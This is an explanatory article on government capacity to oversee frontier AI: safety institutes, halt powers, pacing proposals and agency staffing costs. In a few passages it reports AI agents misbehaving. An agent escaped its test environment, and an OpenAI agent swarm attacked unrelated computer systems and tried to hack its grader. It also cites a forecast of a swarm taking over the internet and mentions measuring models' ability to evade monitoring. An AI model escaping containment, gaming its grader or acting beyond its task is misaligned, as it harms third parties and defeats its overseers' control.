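# Government capacity to oversee more capable AI systems

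## What does it mean for a government to have the capacity to oversee AI?

Oversight capacity is a government's practical ability to understand, test, monitor and, if necessary, stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The term is mostly used about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A model stops being a frontier model when stronger ones arrive, so an agency that has learned to test one generation has to learn again with the next.

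Since 2023, several governments have set up safety institutes, which study and test advanced AI but usually have no power to regulate it. They mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some people propose a hold on AI development, a rule or agreement that would temporarily keep models from passing a stated level of capability. Some of these proposals would lift the hold only once governments can oversee the models that come next, so whether safety institutes are strong enough has become a policy question.

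The debate focuses mainly on three bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US centre, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only regulator of the three and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

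The American centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan the commerce secretary announced in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It was officially using its present name by 24 November 2026, when it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The latest change probably follows from a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

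### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing AI consists of four tasks: understanding what models can do, judging whether a given model is acceptable, learning of failures, and stopping a deployment. These tasks require different people and legal powers, and a government can be good at one but unable to do another.

To understand what models can do, a government needs to study the whole field more than any single product. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The finding didn't require any company to act, but it is useful to a minister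 considering restrictions on a closed model, because a freely downloadable equivalent may be half a year away.

To judge a model, officials need a test result and a standard to compare it with. An evaluation can show that a model finds software flaws faster than its predecessor, but how much of that ability is too much is a political decision. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capability. This designation identifies models that deserve a closer look, but the order sets no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. The benchmark also leaves out biological and chemical risks.

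Tests before release cover only a small part of what users will try, so officials also need to learn of failures once people start using a model, including people inside the company that built it. This requires incident reports, meaning reports that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or has escaped its operator's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued at a panel on failures to contain AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into the models that companies use internally.

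To stop a deployment, a government needs halt power, which is the legal authority to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model, and a practical way to enforce the order. Enforcement is simple for a closed model because the developer can switch it off. When the company Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, customers' workflows "went dark overnight on a single government directive", according to Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher. Developers cannot switch off open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download on 16 June 2026. The US centre could assess the model, but no agency can recall the copies on private machines.

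### Capacity, authority and independence

A government may take on all four tasks and still do them badly, for largely unrelated reasons. It may lack capacity, which means people who can run an evaluation, computers to run it on, and access to the models. It may lack authority, which is the legal power to demand information, set conditions or order a stop. Or its agency may lack independence, which is the freedom to reach an unwelcome finding and act on it.

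In 1984, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society, and infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions. A government that can order a model off the market by decree, but does not know who runs copies of it or what the model can do, has despotic power over AI but little infrastructural power.

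In his 2013 essay "What Is Governance?", the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed judging a bureaucracy's capacity separately from its autonomy, meaning the discretion politicians leave to its officials. He did not think more autonomy was always better, because officials need enough freedom to respond to circumstances but answer to nobody if they have no instructions at all. He also argued that the right amount of autonomy rises with capacity, since competent officials use discretion better. On that view, a new AI agency with few experts has a weaker case for autonomy than an experienced one. A technical regulator needs independence from companies as well as from politicians, because it may otherwise come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

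AISI is an example of capacity without authority. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before their release, but it gets access to those models by collaborating with the companies. AISI describes its work as testing, advising policymakers and funding research, and mentions no power to compel access or hold back a release. A company can ignore its findings or stop cooperating.

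The EU AI Office has the opposite problem. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models with access to source code, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office significantly underresourced for this mandate. He wrote that the unit for models with systemic risk is small, and that the pool of independent experts qualified to evaluate frontier models is even smaller. An office in that position can order an evaluation but has few people to carry it out or check it. Christoph was writing in May, before these powers took effect, so he was assessing the office's resources, not its performance.

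By the summer of 2026, the United States federal government had skilled testers and, in practice, the ability to hold back a release, and both answered to the White House. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts these events and grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner objects that the administration keeps its rules secret and that neither the courts nor Congress has a settled role in the decision, so a president could favour one company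 over another. He presents this as a danger and gives no example of a release decision that depended on such favouritism.

Dependence on industry can be less visible. NIST calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing, and also tasks it with guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The centre therefore examines companies whose interests it also represents abroad, though this does not amount to regulatory capture.

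### The information gap

All four tasks are harder because developers know far more about their models than officials do. A developer chooses the training data, watches the model develop over months and runs its own tests. Its engineers also learn elicitation, which means finding the tools, prompts and computing budget that bring out the model's full ability. An outside tester who does this badly will underestimate what the model can do and may report that a dangerous model is safe. The developer's staff may also have used the model in their own work for some time before any official sees it.

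Government officials get access to a model later than its developer does, and they see only what the developer shows them. Under the White House's June order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In that time, government testers have to learn how the model behaves, elicit its abilities, and reach conclusions they can defend against the developer's own.

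Governments lack some of the information that developers have, and they can use legal authority to get it. Christoph treats the power to demand documents as the foundation of EU enforcement, since without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations. But a safety report is of limited use to a reader who cannot tell which test the company left out. To spot such omissions, a government needs people with skills like the developer's, many of whom have worked for developers. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

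An agency can therefore lose some of its independence by closing the gap. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 discussion of how Beijing might handle a very capable Chinese model, one contributor remarked that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI race. This is an informed impression rather than a finding, but any government that took its technical advice from the companies it oversees would face the same problem.

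Government agencies hold classified information that companies lack about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons. This may be why CAISI concentrates on those risks and why Trump's order gave the NSA the decision on cyber thresholds. Officials have no comparable advantage on other questions, such as whether a model behaves differently during a test or what it does inside the company.

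### What "permitting" a model means today

In the strict sense, a permit is an approval that a developer must have before acting. A government could require one to train a model, release it, or transfer it abroad. Commentators also use "licensing" and "permitting" more loosely for any arrangement in which a company waits to hear from a government. Among the United States, the EU, the UK and China, only China has a standing legal procedure that works as approval before release, and it applies to services offered to the public, not to models themselves.

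The EU's AI Act places duties on developers and lets the AI Office act against those that breach them, but it does not require the office to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on the market. In the UK, AISI's tests before release result in advice rather than a permit.

The American position is less clear. Section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nonetheless argues that the order lays the groundwork for a mandatory system by setting up a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

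Events in June then moved practice away from the text. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, describes it in much the same way. Their agreement is some evidence for that description, although both generalise from the government's dealings with two companies within a few weeks. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* more cautiously described the government's actions in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. By 13 October the administration had still not published its framework. As Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, this left it unclear even which models are subject to the framework.

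Members of Congress have drafted firmer versions. Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a House bill, would go further by requiring laboratories to obtain credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before they could work on "advanced" AI at all, well before any release, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The White House has leaned away from regulation. On 29 September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

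China's procedure rests on Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. An earlier draft would have made providers apply for the assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Article 17 does not specify the timing, but officials apply it as a check before launch.

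*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study published under the pseudonym Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers to reconstruct how China reviews AI models before launch. A company submits records of its internal tests and opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace authorities, who try the model. If they object, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. No model formally fails, but it does not go online until the Cyberspace Administration of China is satisfied. Angela Huyue Zhang sees this as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan sees it as closer to licensing because regulators withhold their acceptance until they are content with a model's safety and security. The interviews fit Sheehan's reading better, at least for chatbots and other public products.

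The lawyers all expected the officials to prioritize political content, and in July 2026 a ChinaTalk contributor saw no sign that the government monitored releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Beijing has since added a check on transfers abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reported in October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

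The Chinese system has also reached a capacity limit. By August 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 190 models, and one of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the filings. The agency was considering reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk models.

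## Should stronger models wait until governments can oversee them?

Supporters of waiting argue that developers cannot be the only judges of whether their own models are safe, so someone else must be able to judge them. Because that ability takes longer to build than the next model, they conclude that permission for the next model should wait until the ability exists. Such a rule contains a readiness condition, something that must be true before a hold ends or a stronger model may go ahead.

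### How well the steps hold

The first step has support from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in November 2026 that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had written that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. Karpf agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and applied the point to Amodei, whose company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

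Similar doubts surround OpenAI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the company's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, but pointed out that its executives back a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Developers have a stake in whether stronger models should wait, because caution costs them money, though none of this proves that they judge their models badly. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped its test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

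The second step leaves open who the other judge should be. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Either way, the government could block a release, so officials would still have to understand the results well enough to act on them.

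The third step is that AI capabilities advance faster than governments' capacity to oversee them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. Lawmaking is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before the EU AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Technical expertise can grow faster than that, and AISI assembled its team of testers in about three years. The step is therefore more convincing for legal authority than for expertise.

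Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion follows only if models released during the gap could do irreparable harm. Governments have let many technologies spread first and regulated them later. Amodei argues for treating AI differently because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, and the case for waiting rather than catching up later depends heavily on such forecasts.

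### Who has proposed what

The best-known early proposal was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter's signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Alongside the pause, they wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on AI governance, including "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", but they did not make these regulators a condition for ending the pause.

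Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors came closer to saying that stronger models should wait until governments are ready in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that, until adequate protections were ready, governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying abilities. They wanted governments to start building that capacity immediately. They also favoured rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

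In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Having excellent government testers would not be enough to meet either condition.

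Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" at the time. His September 2026 plan begins with companies giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would use the time gained to make models behave as intended and to safeguard them, and the evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so.

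In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors without people in charge. Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

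On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy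 way of saying that there are no limits.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

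Most of these proposals make the wait depend on how safe the models are, and only Bengio and his co-authors put much weight on what governments can do. But somebody has to decide whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, and if no outsider is competent to decide, the company will. So a condition about safeguards requires a competent outside judge, even if its supporters do not mention one. OpenAI has accepted a version of this point. In *Our principles*, it says it expects periods in which it must work with governments and others to solve serious safety problems before going further.

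### Six objections

By the time a government is ready to oversee one generation of models, it may face another. An article in Lawfare warned that the definitions of AI in many state and federal proposals may not cover future models, which are likely to differ significantly in capability and reliability. An agency could pass every readiness test set for it and find within months that the tests cover outdated risks. Supporters of making stronger models wait could address this by defining readiness as the ability to keep up. For example, a rule might require officials to have tested each of the last several frontier models within a few weeks of getting access. Under this definition, a government can lose its readiness, so the rule must specify what happens to models already in use when it does.

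Agencies also learn by regulating real models, so an agency that waits until it is ready may never become ready. Amodei made this complaint about the 2023 pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI makes a related case for learning from successive model releases, arguing that theory and laboratory work cannot predict every problem.

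A hold on stronger models would still leave the current ones in use, and Amodei now calls these an almost endless gold mine of insight. Officials could also study a new model inside the company that developed it before its release. They would miss only evidence of how the public uses it, though that evidence matters more the longer a hold lasts.

Amodei doubts that rival countries would wait, and he considers a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But the lead may be shorter than that. In AISI's comparison of hacking abilities, recent Chinese models were about half a year behind. On that measure, a year-long hold in the United States would probably use up the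 whole lead unless export controls on chips slowed Chinese developers or China agreed to a similar hold.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process to work out how countries could verify each other's compliance, drawing on arms-control methods designed for periods of low trust. The process would answer the objection if it succeeded, but it would have to begin well before the hold. For a country acting alone, the objection is a reason to prefer short holds to long ones.

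A condition that officials control may never be met. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their spent fuel permanently. The federal government never opened a repository, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Electricity companies could not meet the condition themselves, and federal officials had little reason to hurry. Stronger AI models could be held up in the same way if a legislature refused to fund the agency meant to oversee them, and opponents of AI would have a motive to keep that agency weak. This is a practical worry in the United States, where Stanton describes AI legislation as largely stalled.

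One response to the risk of an indefinite wait is to accept it. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and anyone who means this should be willing to wait indefinitely. This response is weaker for the next ordinary frontier model, because a long delay would also hold back medical and scientific uses. A fairer rule for such models would set a deadline for the government as well as a duty for the company.

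Concentrated state power is a danger in itself. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also warns that giving the state too much power leads to tyranny, and that AI could make it easier to seize power suddenly. He would limit the blocking power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This concern already applies in practice, since the American government held back models in June 2026 under rules it did not publish.

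Supporters can respond that a readiness condition would constrain a power that governments already use. Officials would first have to show that they could test a model competently, and a court or legislature could review their evidence. This works only if the agency does not certify itself. Even then, a government that keeps a model from the public might go on using it for surveillance or war. A hold that exempted the state's own agencies would worsen the concentration of power.

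The last objection is that governments should worry less about the models and more about the society that receives them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They favour a broad set of defences and regard resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, as the most neglected. For example, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming integral to running critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A hold on the next model would do little to reduce the risks from AI that power companies and hospitals have already installed. Resilience also protects against foreign and open-weight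 models, which a national hold would not cover.

Resilience also takes time to build, and a hold on stronger models could provide some of that time. Offices and hospitals adopt AI slowly, which already gives everyone time to adapt, and this is a strong argument that a hold isn't needed to prepare for economic disruption. The argument is weak for cyberattacks, which are among the main reasons for wanting a hold, because a criminal can use a new model to try to break into a hospital's computers on the day it comes out.

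### Three forms of condition

How well a readiness condition can meet these objections depends on its form. A fixed checklist states everything a government must have before a hold ends, such as a certain number of testers, a legal power to demand documents and a rehearsed halt procedure. The list is easy to understand, and officials cannot add new demands at the last moment, but it goes out of date quickly. The governance measures in the 2023 letter included watermarks to help people tell real content from synthetic, but did not mention agents that attack other computers, the problem that helped change Amodei's mind three years later.

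The requirements a government must meet could rise as models become more dangerous. Companies' written policies already take a similar approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and other developers should pause related work, and that they should resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A readiness condition would apply the same idea to governments. A model that could help someone make a weapon would have to wait until the government could test for that ability and respond to its misuse, while a less dangerous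 model could go ahead.

This form depends on a good measure of capability, and nobody has one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Perplexity, one proposed measure, reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. Perplexity therefore misses most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

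Kaplan's figures also suggest that pretraining loss, a form of perplexity in which lower is better, can be a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also worries that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as able. Another of his worries is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. A government using such a limit would need several measures and would have to revise them as developers adapted.

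A hold that expires by default has an end date, after which stronger models may proceed unless someone with the authority to renew the hold does so. The 2023 letter did not propose one, because its six months were a minimum. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small, voluntary example, though it restricts how the company uses a new model in its own research and does not delay release. If the government does nothing, this kind of hold lapses, whereas one that depends on a checklist stays in place. However, the end date may arrive before the agency is ready, and companies that expected this would have little reason to help it prepare.

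| Objection | Fixed checklist | Requirements that rise with capability | Hold that expires by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target keeps moving | Not met, because the list ages | Met, if the measures are good | Partly met, because officials can revise the terms at each renewal |
| Agencies learn from real models | Partly met, because current models stay in use | Mostly met, because less dangerous new models still come out | Mostly met, if the hold is short |
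| Rival countries will not wait | Not met | Partly met, because only the most dangerous models wait | Partly met, because the date limits the time lost |
| The condition may never be met | Not met | Not met for the most capable models | Met, unless renewal becomes routine |
| State power is a danger | Partly met, because the demands are fixed | Poorly met, because officials choose the thresholds | Partly met, because the power lapses without a fresh decision |
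| Resilience matters more | Met only if the list includes it | Met only if the requirements include it | Partly met, because defenders get time and a date to work towards |

A legislature could combine the three forms. Capability thresholds would decide which models have to wait, a short public list would state what the government must be able to do about each danger, and the hold would end on a set date even if the government still couldn't do those things. Renewing the hold could require a vote or a published finding, so that officials had to explain the delay. This design would meet more of the objections than any single form, but rivals would still need to slow down too if the hold lasted longer than the lead over them. Legislators would also have to choose which mistake they prefer, because an end date eventually lets a dangerous model through if the government is still unready, while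 an open-ended hold may keep a safe model from the public for years.

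## How many experts does an oversight agency need, and what do they cost?

A government that holds back stronger models until it has a competent oversight agency must decide how large that agency should be and how to pay for it. The most detailed public costing comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In 2026 it estimated what the US centre, now CAISSI, would need to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. A limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and an equipped one $84 million. The centre had about $15 million at the time.

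The limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and write basic standards. It would have little time to work with industry or other governments. The equipped centre could test more thoroughly and more often, and advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI projects. It could also help set up a network for banks, utilities and other essential services to warn each other of attacks that use AI.

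### How the estimate works

IFP grouped the centre's tasks into four workstreams and estimated the staff for each, after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies such as AISI. It assumed a technical employee would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It then multiplied this by about 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's budget, to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives roughly $350,000 per person.

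We calculated the approximate headcounts in this table by dividing the cost of each workstream by $350,000. They are not IFP's figures.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
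| Total | $52.0 million | about 150 |

Managers and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, add 15 to 25 people and $5 million to $9 million. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for other overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for outside contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. This brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million, somewhat below IFP's upper figure of $84 million. In all, the equipped centre would employ about 165 to 175 people, and the limited one perhaps 50 to 60.

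The cost per person affects the total budget most, because overheads, contracts and computing are all calculated as percentages of staff costs. If each employee cost $500,000 instead of $350,000, the equipped centre would need about $120 million a year. IFP acknowledges that using the same salary for everyone overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

The estimate also depends on how long a test stays useful. Nearly half the money for the four workstreams goes to developing evaluations and standards. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so the people who built them could move to other work. That looks optimistic for frontier models. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much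 faster, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Once the best models pass a test, it is little use for measuring how much better the next ones are. An agency that has to replace its tests with every generation of models will need its 70 or so developers permanently.

Computing is a smaller part of the estimate, at about $5 million a year. Tripling it would add only about $10 million, but these figures leave out the cost of building a secure facility to hold a company's model. The estimate also assumes that other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, will help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

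IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That is about ten times the cost of the equipped centre, but it measures relative effort rather than need, because testing a model takes about as much work in a large country as in a small one. In absolute terms, Britain spends about eight times the US centre's regular budget of $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so the equipped centre would roughly match AISI's spending.

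### Other estimates

An earlier proposal would cost more per expert. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an enlarged "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Technical researchers would make up 40 to 60 per cent of the staff, and another 25 to 35 per cent would work on security, including simulated attacks on models. If the lowest budget is for the smallest staff and the highest is for the largest, CAISI+ would cost about $840,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee, compared with about $560,000 for the equipped centre.

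CAISI+ would also need $155 million to $275 million to set up, equal to two to three years of the equipped centre's whole budget. Some tests require a copy of the model itself, and anyone who stole that copy could run it without the developer's safeguards. The proposal therefore includes a computing facility that could withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but making it that secure would require new research, and building it would take a long time. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting work on it before the agency is fully staffed.

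Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommends that the EU's AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. In 2026 the whole office had just over 140 staff, with about 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. New duties raise the number required. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the office was planning to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision.

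These proposals mostly fall between 80 and 200 experts. The two American ones both use AISI as a point of comparison, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The jobs also differ. The EU AI Office is a regulator, so it needs people to read companies' documents, negotiate with them and defend its decisions in court.

American politicians have been moving towards the same range. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The money would also have to cover licensing private auditors and handling reports of safety incidents, which IFP's estimate does not include. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood), a brief for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute,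 recommends $50 million to $100 million.

In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a narrower bill of Obernolte's that provides only $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The committee's senior Democrat would have supported the amendment.

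### Hiring against private pay

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The Star reported that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value later rose many times over. People who own shares in AI companies can lose far more by selling them than by taking a lower salary.

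American limits are similar. In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 and the scale for top officials at $250,600, the salary of a cabinet secretary. Salvador and colleagues compare these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. Agencies can offer bonuses, but an employee on the ordinary scale cannot receive more than $250,600 in total. An agency needs special permission to go higher by offering "critical position pay".

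The law is a bigger obstacle than money. Raising 150 technical salaries from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost about $46 million a year before overheads, which is a lot for the centre but very little for the federal government. The higher salaries still wouldn't match the largest private offers, and Congress might find it hard to defend paying a model tester twice as much as the secretary of commerce.

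Governments can at least hire faster. American agencies can use direct-hire authority to skip many of the usual steps when candidates are scarce, and the Office of Personnel Management has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028. Agencies can also place some jobs in the "excepted service", outside the ordinary competitive process, and recruit particular people for them. Salvador and colleagues find that direct hire makes it easier to choose among candidates but does little to attract them.

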